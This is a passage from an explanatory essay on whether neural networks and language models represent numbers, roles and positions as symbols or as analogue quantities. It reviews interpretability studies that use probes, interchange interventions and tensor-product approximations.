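Philosophers disagree about whether symbols need separate locations. Martin Davies, whose definition of tacit knowledge Budding applied to language models, imagined a drinks machine that takes four kinds of coin. In Lormand's version, round coins produce coffee and square ones tea, while red coins add milk and blue ones don't. Davies counts a coin's shape and colour as two elements of a code, because a separate mechanism responds to each. Lormand objects that the shape and colour are in the same place, so neither is part of the coin in the way that a word is part of a sentence. But discrete elements can recombine without separate locations, as the two shapes and two colours do in the four coins.

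A tensor product doesn't have to contain symbols, however. Its fillers could be analogue quantities, such as the vectors (1.2, 1.6) for 40 kilometres and (1.8, 2.4) for 60 in the invented layer from earlier. With one role for the outward journey and another for the return, a network could store both distances in one vector and recover each. The distances would recombine as easily as Anna and Ben, but they would still lie along a continuous line.

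### Numbers in different sentences

In a language model, the initial vector for each token is the same whatever the prompt (though some models add information about its position), and only the later layers change it. Silver and Mitchell (2023), in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, describe variation in the brain similarly. They treat the patterns for "tomato" when someone thinks of eating one and when she thinks of throwing one as the results of operations on a single generic representation. They assume this, though, and starting from a generic representation does not guarantee that later stages can still recover it.

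In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how vectors for the numbers 1 to 9 vary with the task. They wrote five sentences for each task, such as "I have a total of 3 apples" for quantity and "The number before four is three" for order. They recorded the vectors in four language models, mainly from a layer three quarters of the way through.

In Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematics, the vectors for different tasks lay mostly in different directions. The main directions of variation in one task usually accounted for less than 20 per cent of the variation in another, though this rose to 36 to 42 per cent for the tasks of naming the number before and the number after. But the arrangement of the numbers hardly changed. When Hu and colleagues looked for the linear combinations of activations that matched best between two tasks, the average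 correlation was typically 0.80 to 0.90, though it was lower for sentences about odd and even numbers or primes.

In a separate test on all four models, they shifted, rotated and resized the arrangement from one task to fit the arrangement from another. The average mismatch was about 0.01, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled which number was which. So 3 stays between 2 and 4 in every task, even though its vector changes from task to task.

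A tensor product would produce the same combination of results. Anna's contribution to a sentence is (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6) when she sees and (0.8, −0.6, 1.6, −1.2) when she is seen. These vectors are at right angles, so they share no direction, but a linear map turns either into the other. If the number is the filler and the task is the role, we would expect little overlap and a high correlation. We would expect the same if the model had a separate analogue scale for each task, because a linear map can also turn one scale into another.

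The correlations may also be too high. The method searches for the combinations that match best, and with only five sentences for each of nine numbers, it could find good matches by chance. Hu and colleagues report a comparison with shuffled numbers for the rotation test but not for the correlations.

More importantly, they did not test whether the models use the shared arrangement. Suppose a later layer has to recognise the 3 in "3 apples" and the 3 in "the number before four is three" as the same number. It could apply a different operation for each task, as a tensor product with separate roles would require. Or it could apply one operation to both, if the small part of the variation shared across tasks is enough to identify the number. The rest of the variation might have little to do with numbers. Three of the four models learned by predicting the next token, so the vector for 3 in "3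 apples" probably also contains information about which words are likely to follow.

### Words arranged on a grid by the prompt

Prompts can also give a word a new meaning. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" at random on a grid. They took a random walk from neighbour to neighbour and gave Llama-3.1-8B the resulting list of words, without mentioning the grid. After enough words, the model began to give a high probability to the neighbours of the last word, which were the only words that could come next in the walk.

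The vectors changed as well. Park and colleagues averaged the recent vectors for each word and found that the averages had themselves formed a grid. To measure this, they used a quantity called the Dirichlet energy:

*E* = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖²

*A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 if they aren't, and *x*ᵢ is the average vector for word *i*. The energy falls as neighbouring words move closer together in activation space. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb steeply. (It would also fall to zero if all the vectors became identical, but the grid would then have disappeared.)

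When the words formed a ring instead, the representations of "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, reflecting their usual relationship as fruits. Around layer 26, they were almost opposite each other, matching their places on the ring in the prompt.

"Apple" can take on a new meaning and still be a symbol, as when a spy uses it as a code name for a bridge. But the new arrangement looks more like a map, since words that are close on the grid are close in activation space. It could be an analogue representation of position that the model builds from the words as it reads the prompt.

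The grid could also appear without the model using it. In a random walk, the word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours, so if attention adds a little of each word's vector to the next one, the averages for neighbouring words will become more similar. Park and colleagues have some evidence that the model does use the grid. In a preliminary test, changing the vectors along the grid's main directions affected how well the model predicted the next word.

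*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) examines the same task further. Models generally formed the new arrangement, though some lost it as the list grew longer. The paper distinguishes continuing the walk immediately from predicting a valid next word after an instruction several tokens long, and it reports that models have trouble using what they have learned. An arrangement that helped a model only to continue the list would be a poor candidate for a map, because people can use a map to answer many different questions.

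The days of the week make it easier to see what stays the same. Language models already arrange them in a circle from Monday to Sunday. Park and colleagues arranged the days in a different order around a ring and gave Llama pairs of neighbours from it. The two directions in which Llama's vectors for the days varied most still showed the ordinary week, and the next two showed the new ring. With enough examples, Llama predicted the new neighbours well.

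The vector for Monday had therefore changed but kept its old relations to the other days. To test whether Monday had also kept its old role, an experimenter could present the list and then ask the model which day follows Monday in an ordinary week. A correct answer would suggest that some later operation still uses the old circle. If the experimenter then disturbed only the directions that contain the new ring, the model should make mistakes about the list but not about the week.

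### What the rest of the network treats as the same

To tell whether a vector that varies with context is a symbol, we need to know which differences affect what the later layers compute. Niklasson and Boden (1999), in *Content, Context and Connectionist Networks*, cite the psychologist Stephen Palmer's principle that a representation contains only the information that some operation can obtain from it. Their simplest example is a network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, and one output unit. The unit computes −3.7*x* + 9.4*y* − 3.2 and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.

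The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1) are a distance of 1 apart but produce similar outputs, 0.998 and 0.92. The inputs (0, 0.2) and (0, 0.5) are only 0.3 apart but produce different outputs, 0.21 and 0.82. Anyone who grouped the inputs by distance alone would misjudge which ones produce similar outputs.

Niklasson and Boden also trained a larger network on the facts that birds and sparrows can fly and penguins can't. Its weights divided the space of possible vectors into regions. The vector for Tweety, a new penguin, fell in the region for things that cannot fly, so the network correctly classified Tweety as unable to fly. The vector did not have to match the one for "penguin". But if it had fallen outside that region, the network would have classified Tweety as able to fly, even if the two vectors were similar.

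An experimenter could apply the same approach to the number 3 in a language model by taking its vector from a sentence about apples, putting it into a sentence about the order of numbers, and checking whether the model continues as if "3" appeared there. If it does, the later layers treat the vectors from the two sentences as the same number despite their differences. The experimenter could then move the vector gradually towards the one for 4. As with the circular code for digits, a sudden switch in the model's continuations would favour a discrete symbol, while a steady change would favour an analogue quantity, although uncertainty between two symbols could also produce a steady change.

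## What probes and interventions inside the network add

Researchers can read every activation in a neural network, replace any of them and run the later layers again, whereas those who study mental imagery can't change one part of a person's thought and leave the rest alone. Access to the activations provides two kinds of evidence that outputs alone can't. A probe shows that information about a variable is available in the activation vectors, and an intervention shows whether the output depends on that information.

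A network can contain information that has little effect on its output. This may be true of the model that answered "four" for nearly every animal, even though a probe could usually pick out the five-legged ones. Interventions can expose such cases, because changing information that the later layers don't use should leave the answer unchanged.

### An interchange intervention step by step

An interchange intervention copies the value of one variable from one run of a network into another run. Suppose that a model gives distances in kilometres or miles, and that a layer of two units contains both the distance and the choice of unit. As in the earlier invented layer, the position along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 2 for 40 kilometres and 3 for 60. The direction (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to it, and the position along this one is 1 if the user wants kilometres and −1 if the user wants miles.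 The experimenter then takes these steps:

1. She runs the network on a prompt that asks for a distance of 40 kilometres, in kilometres. The vector is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.0, 1.0), and the answer is "40".
2. She runs it on a prompt that asks for a distance of 60 kilometres, in miles. The vector is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) − 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (1.0, 3.0), and the answer is "37".
3. She copies only the position along the distance direction from the miles run into the kilometres run, which gives 3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.6, 1.8).
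4. She lets the later layers continue from this new vector.
5. She checks whether the answer is now "60".

The answer "60" would be good evidence because neither original run produced it. It combines the distance from one prompt with the unit of measurement from the other. If she had copied the whole vector, the network would have answered "37". If she had copied only the first unit's activation, the vector would have been (1.0, 1.0), which stands for 28 kilometres and no clear choice of unit of measurement.

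In a real network, nobody knows the right directions in advance. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search to find them. Researchers write a simple program with named variables and work out what it would do if one variable took its value from another run. They train a rotation of activation space so that swapping positions along some of the rotated axes makes the network behave like the program. Finally, they measure how often this works for swaps they did not use in training.

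A successful swap alone does not reveal the format. The five steps would work equally well if the layer had a separate, arbitrary pattern for each distance, because copying a symbol transfers its value just as copying a magnitude does. To learn about format, researchers also have to look at how the values are arranged and how the swaps fail.

### Counting without numerals

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied this method to small networks that had learned to reproduce a quantity. Each network received 1 to 20 tokens and then a signal, after which it had to produce the same number of response tokens and stop. It never saw a numeral, and the training examples left out the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17. Some of the networks were recurrent, reading one token at a time and carrying a single vector forward. Others were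 transformers with one or two layers.

The researchers compared the recurrent networks with two programs. One raises a single count as the tokens arrive, lowers it with each response, and stops when it reaches zero. The other counts the tokens and responses separately and stops when the totals are equal. When the response token differed from the tokens to be counted, the results of the swaps fitted the single-count program better.

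In one of these networks, which had 20 units, the count appeared as a position along a line. The position moved one way in fairly regular steps as tokens arrived, then moved back during the response. Copying the position into another sequence transferred the count correctly 83 per cent of the time. On the covariation definition, this representation is analogue even though it moves in steps, like the ticking clock hand.

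Grant and colleagues call the count variable "graded" and "symbol-like". In a network with 128 units, swaps became steadily less accurate as the two counts grew larger or further apart. We might expect failures to be spread evenly if each count had its own unrelated symbol, but unequal practice could make swaps of large counts less reliable in a symbolic or an analogue format, just as it can produce a size effect when people compare symbols. The networks had more practice with small counts, since they pass through 1, 2 and 3 on the way to 20, and the examples used to train the rotation had the same imbalance.

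The researchers liken their results to the size and distance effects in people, but the comparison works only for size. People compare two digits more easily when the numbers are further apart, whereas swaps between distant counts failed more often. Those swaps may have failed because a large change in the count produces a combination of activations that the network has never had to process.

Correlations inside a network need checking. In the 20-unit network, the activations of two units closely followed the count, yet copying those two activations from one sequence to another produced the right number of responses only 40 per cent of the time. The errors had no consistent pattern, such as being off by one. We would expect this if the count was spread over many units, as in the example where copying one activation gave 28 kilometres.

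The two-layer transformers were just as accurate but worked differently. Grant and colleagues replaced a transformer's entire latest vector after the first layer with the vector from a sequence at a different stage. The transformer still produced the original number of responses about 96 per cent of the time, so the vector could not have been carrying a running count. The evidence suggests that these networks instead go back over all the tokens at every step and add up their contributions, with some help from the tokens' positions. The outputs alone could not have shown whether a network kept a running count or recounted at each step.

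### Abstract roles in a language model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a variable that has no size, unlike the quantity Grant's networks had to represent. They gave Llama-3-70B two examples of a pattern and an incomplete third, all made of random words. In an ABA pattern, such as "cat dog cat, pen cup pen, sun map", the last word of each group repeats the first, so the model should continue with "sun". In an ABB pattern it should repeat "map". Psychologists had used such patterns to argue that seven-month-old infants process symbols. The model was right 95 per cent of the time.

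The researchers compared contexts such as "cat dog cat" (ABA) and "dog cat cat" (ABB) to test whether the model represents a word's role separately from the word itself. Both contexts end in "cat", but it repeats the first word in ABA and the second in ABB. They copied the activations at this final "cat" from the ABB context into the ABA context. The copy should make no difference if those activations carried only the word, but should shift the model's prediction from "sun" towards "map" if they carried its role.

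The researchers measured this shift with a score:

*s* = (*m*′ − *u*′) − (*m* − *u*)

Here *m* and *u* are the model's scores for "map" and "sun" before the change, and *m*′ and *u*′ are the scores afterwards. If "map" went from 3 to 6 and "sun" from 8 to 4, *s* would be (6 − 4) − (3 − 8) = 7. A positive *s* shows a shift in the expected direction, even if "map" still scores lower than "sun".

The test picked out three groups of attention heads. Heads in early layers assign each word a role according to which other word it matches. Heads in the middle layers use the examples to predict which role comes next, and heads in later layers find the word with that role in the incomplete example. When the researchers disabled the highest-scoring heads in any group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling low-scoring heads in the same layers had that effect only when almost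 none were left.

This is good evidence for a symbolic representation of a word's role, because the same role can combine with any word. The vector for "cat" has to change with the words around it because those words determine its role, so sensitivity to context creates the symbol here.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, showed that a network can give the right answers without a symbolic mechanism. They trained networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. In some training sets, any token could take either role. In others, half of the tokens appeared only as A and half only as B, so a network could identify the pattern from a single token without comparing tokens. Networks trained on either kind of set reached nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind.

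The researchers then subtracted the average vector for role A and added the one for role B, or the reverse. This switched the answer in 98 per cent of cases for networks trained with unrestricted tokens, and in almost none for networks whose tokens always had the same role. Networks that had relied on particular tokens should also fail when those tokens change roles, and they did with a vocabulary of 100 tokens. With larger vocabularies, networks coped with the reversal even after restricted training. The intervention revealed a difference that ordinary tests had missed, and reversing the roles then revealed it in behaviour too.

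### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

There is also evidence for symbolic structure with many more than two roles. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether a tensor product, the sum of fillers and roles from the example of Anna and Ben, could replace a network's own vectors. They first proposed which elements and positions matter. Their method, DISCOVER, then learned a vector for each element and each position, and a linear transformation that brought the tensor product as close as possible to the network's vectors. Finally, they replaced the network's vectors with these approximations and checked whether it still gave the right answer.

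The formula fails if it encodes positions in a way that doesn't suit the task. For small recurrent networks that reversed lists of letters, a formula that numbered the letters from both ends worked at least 99.98 per cent of the time. Formulas that numbered them only from the left, or that recorded which letters were present without their positions, did badly. For networks that sorted the letters alphabetically, a task where the original order doesn't matter, the formula without positions worked well.

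McCoy and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and three kinds of sentence rewriting. In every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the variable parts of the input. With roles suited to each task, such as "adjective describing the object", accuracy on every task stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of normal.

The formula also let the researchers make precise changes to the network's internal representations. In the sum −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the vector for 3 and added the vector for 8 in the same position. This should change the answer from −14 to −34, and changes of this type worked 98 per cent of the time. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" to the economists in the representation, without changing the prompt. When the task was to put a sentence into the present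 tense, in 98 per cent of cases the model responded as if the adjective had moved. Across 31 types of change, the average success rate was 90 per cent.

These results strongly support a symbolic representation of position in a sentence, list or expression. They provide much less evidence about how the network represents the elements in those positions. DISCOVER learns a separate vector for each element, and the vectors for 3, 4 and 5 could lie in order along a line, so the formula would fit just as well if the network represented numbers in analogue form.

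### Numbers on a helix and characters on a curve

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that three medium-sized language models arrange numbers along a generalised helix. An ordinary helix is like a spiral staircase, where someone climbing keeps getting higher while the direction they face repeats with every turn. Interventions showed that the models depend strongly on this arrangement for addition and subtraction, and to some extent for multiplication, integer division and modular arithmetic.

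They propose that the models add by a "Clock" algorithm, which combines the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. The idea is easiest to see on one dial that turns once every 100 numbers. On this dial 27 is at 97.2 degrees and 35 is at 126 degrees. Adding the angles gives 223.2 degrees, which is the position of 62. A network can calculate this position from the coordinates of the original numbers with an identity from trigonometry:

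cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

If this account is right, it is better evidence for an analogue format than an orderly arrangement of vectors, because the operation works on the angles themselves. Swapping the positions of two numbers on the dial would give wrong sums for both. In a symbolic system, someone could swap the two codes and correct the table that interprets them without changing any sum. Logarithmic spacing, by contrast, had only modest effects on the model's answers in Cacioli's work.

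A second example is a task that seems to require sight. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens of various lengths and must compute how many characters are already on the line. If a line holds 50 characters and 46 are taken, a six-letter word won't fit.

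Gurnee and colleagues found that the model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the total as a position on a curve. Attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate the distance to the end of the line. Later, the model arranges its estimates at right angles to each other, so that a straight boundary separates the cases where it should break the line from those where it should not. The researchers confirmed this account with interventions. The character count is therefore an analogue quantity, but the final decision has only two possible outcomes.

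The paper also describes the same curve in terms of separate features, which it compares to place cells, the neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. A count of 46 can be described as a point on the curve or as a pattern of active and inactive features. Psychologists faced the same choice with Verguts's model of digit comparison, which some called analogue and others symbolic. Here the operations help to decide, because twisting a curve to measure the distance to a boundary uses the order of the counts, and an arbitrary list of features would have no such order.

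The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found "implicit discrete state representations" in models solving multi-digit arithmetic problems. These discrete states would still not be symbolic if their arrangement followed the quantity they represent and the model used that arrangement.

### Symbolic positions and analogue quantities

The table shows which format each result favours, with the main reason for caution:

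| Variable | Study | Format favoured | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running count in small recurrent networks | Grant and colleagues | Analogue, in steps | Small counts had more practice |
| Role of a word in an ABA or ABB pattern | Yang and colleagues | Symbolic | The role vectors keep traces of the word |
| Position in a sentence, list or expression | McCoy and colleagues | Symbolic | The researchers chose which positions to test |
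| Numbers in addition | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Analogue | Angles repeat, so only the climb rises throughout |
| Number of characters on a line | Gurnee and colleagues | Analogue | Separate features can describe the same curve |

Much of the apparent disagreement between symbolic and geometric accounts disappears when we consider each variable separately. The symbolic results concern an item's role in a structure, while the analogue results concern quantities. A single model could easily use both, just as a road map names towns and places them to scale. To calculate −2 + 3 × −4, for example, GPT-OSS might use a symbol for the position of the 3 and a point on a helix for its value.

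This also limits what we can conclude from the word "symbolic" in a paper's title. Grant and colleagues call the programs they compare with their networks symbolic algorithms because the programs have distinct variables and explicit rules. But a program's count can correspond to an analogue position in the network, so showing that a network follows a program's steps doesn't show that the network represents each variable in a symbolic format.

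### Approximating a symbolic system

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, warn against inferring symbols from behaviour. Psychologists have long taken people's ability to combine familiar ideas, produce new sentences and learn from a few examples as evidence that human thought is symbolic. Neural networks now do all of these things to a considerable extent. The paper concludes that these abilities are no longer evidence for symbols in either people or networks.

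Its explanation uses a distinction by the vision scientist David Marr. The computational level concerns the task and the best way to carry it out, while the algorithmic level concerns the representations and processes a system actually uses. A network that reliably gives correct sums is following arithmetic at the computational level, but it might compute those sums by rotating through angles. Language models also learn from sentences, computer code and mathematics, which symbolic systems helped produce. We should therefore expect their answers to look symbolic whether or not their representations are.

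One reply is that researchers have now found symbolic mechanisms inside the networks. Griffiths and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that the truth probably lies somewhere between networks that simply implement symbolic systems and networks that don't need symbols. Two of the paper's five authors, Taylor Webb and Thomas McCoy, also worked on the studies of abstract roles and tensor products.

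McCoy and colleagues reach a similar position from their own results, adopting Smolensky's view that networks approach symbolic systems without matching them exactly. They note that their changes to GPT-OSS worked only 90 per cent of the time on average. They also trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from the vector that GPT-OSS produces for the full stop. This network perfectly reconstructed 71 per cent of sentences from vectors in the model's middle layer and 96 per cent from DISCOVER's approximations of those vectors, even though it had never trained on the approximations.

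They take this to mean that the original vectors contain a noisy version of a symbolic structure and that the formula removes the noise. That is plausible, but the formula starts from the actual words and their positions, so it would restore a word that GPT-OSS's vector had lost. The improvement shows that the reconstructing network relies on the structure in the formula, but not that all the information in the formula was already in the model's vector.

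An approximate symbol still counts as a symbol here if the network's later layers respond the same way to slightly different vectors for the same role, just as readers recognise a 4 in different handwriting. Yang and colleagues found that the role vectors in Llama keep some information about the particular word, and they suggest that this could explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others. If so, the differences between vectors affect the answers, and a purely symbolic account of the role would be incomplete.

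### Several explanations for one network

Anderson argued that behaviour can't identify a representation, because a different representation can always produce the same behaviour when paired with a suitable process. Looking inside a network narrows the options but creates a similar problem. The researcher has to choose a mapping from activations to the variables in a proposed explanation, and a flexible mapping can make a wrong explanation appear to fit.

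Grant and colleagues ran into this difficulty when the tokens to be counted and the response tokens were the same. A rotation of activation space no longer gave a good match with either the single-count program or the program with two totals. They then allowed any invertible linear mapping, which can stretch the space and use axes that are not at right angles. This fitted each program more than 95 per cent of the time.

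The two programs are related because the single count equals the number of tokens minus the number of responses. Suppose a network stores both totals and has received eight tokens and produced one response, so that seven responses remain. An experimenter can change the remaining count to three by changing the stored token total from eight to four and leaving the response total at one. The network will then produce three more responses, as the single-count program predicts, even though the network has no separate variable for that count.

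The network's main pattern of activity matched neither program. During the response, its state returned to its starting point and moved in the same direction as before, and its speed and stopping point depended on the number of tokens. Grant and colleagues therefore don't claim that the network has a distinct count variable of the kind they found in the other recurrent networks. They conclude only that such a variable can be recovered from the network's activity and that changing the variable has predictable effects.

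If the mapping is unrestricted, the problem becomes much worse. Suppose a network has memorised the distance between every pair of landmarks on an island, using an arbitrary vector for each pair. A researcher claims that it stores two positions on an internal map and measures the distance between them. Her mapping is a look-up table that turns the vector for "hut, well" into the positions of the hut and the well. To replace the well with the tower, she looks up the vector for "hut, tower" and inserts it, and the network outputs the distance from the hut to the tower. Every intervention succeeds, but the map exists only in her table. Another researcher could use a similar table to argue that the network subtracts symbolic coordinates, and his interventions would succeed too.

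### Choosing between explanations

The obvious remedy is to restrict the mapping. Rotations, linear mappings and tensor products can't carry out arbitrary calculations, so their success is stronger evidence about the network itself. DISCOVER has a further safeguard because it trains its formula only to resemble the network's vectors. Distributed alignment search trains its mapping directly to make interventions succeed, which gives it more opportunity to exploit coincidental patterns.

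But a restriction can also hide a real variable. Copying single units would have missed the count in Grant's 20-unit network. The best guide is what the rest of the network can do with the activations. A layer can easily take a weighted sum of its inputs, so a variable that a linear mapping recovers is one that later layers could plausibly use. If recovering a variable takes a large look-up table, the researcher should show that the network has something equivalent. (Lewis wanted analogue magnitudes to be "almost primitive" for much the same reason.)

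A simple mapping can still fit by accident when there are few examples and thousands of dimensions, so it also needs testing on new inputs. McCoy and colleagues trained DISCOVER without certain combinations, such as the letter C in third place. If a network stored "C in third place" as an indivisible unit, no one could predict its vector from C in other places and other letters in third place. They calculated that the best strategy for a list with *n* unfamiliar combinations would then be to guess their order, which succeeds with a probability of 1/*n*!, or one in six for three combinations.

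DISCOVER did much better than this for nearly all the networks. The main exception was arithmetic in GPT-OSS, where it did not clearly beat guessing. So the successful changes to sums don't show that the model combines numbers and positions as freely as it combines words and positions. The evidence for recombinable symbols is therefore weakest in arithmetic, where an analogue code for the elements is most plausible.

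The look-up table for the island would fail a test of this kind. If the researcher built the table without the pair "hut, tower", she could not find the right vector, even if the hut and the tower appeared in other pairs. If a network had a real internal map, she could work out the missing vector from the two positions.

A good explanation should predict the network's mistakes as well as its successes. Levy and Geva's digit code predicts sums that are off by exactly 10 or 100. Gurnee and colleagues found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the counting mechanism in Claude. If an account of that mechanism can predict which new sequences will disrupt it and whether the count will be too high or too low, researchers have good reason to prefer it to an account that only fits the normal answers.

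Errors could also help to tell the two formats apart for a single variable. An experimenter could add random noise to the part of a recurrent network that carries the count. If the count is a position along a line, the network should start to produce one response too many or too few, and the errors should grow gradually with the noise. If each count has its own cluster and the clusters are in no particular order, small amounts of noise should have no effect, and larger amounts should sometimes turn a 5 into a 17. The experiment would be less informative for the roles in Yang's patterns, because when a variable has only two values, all errors are the same size.
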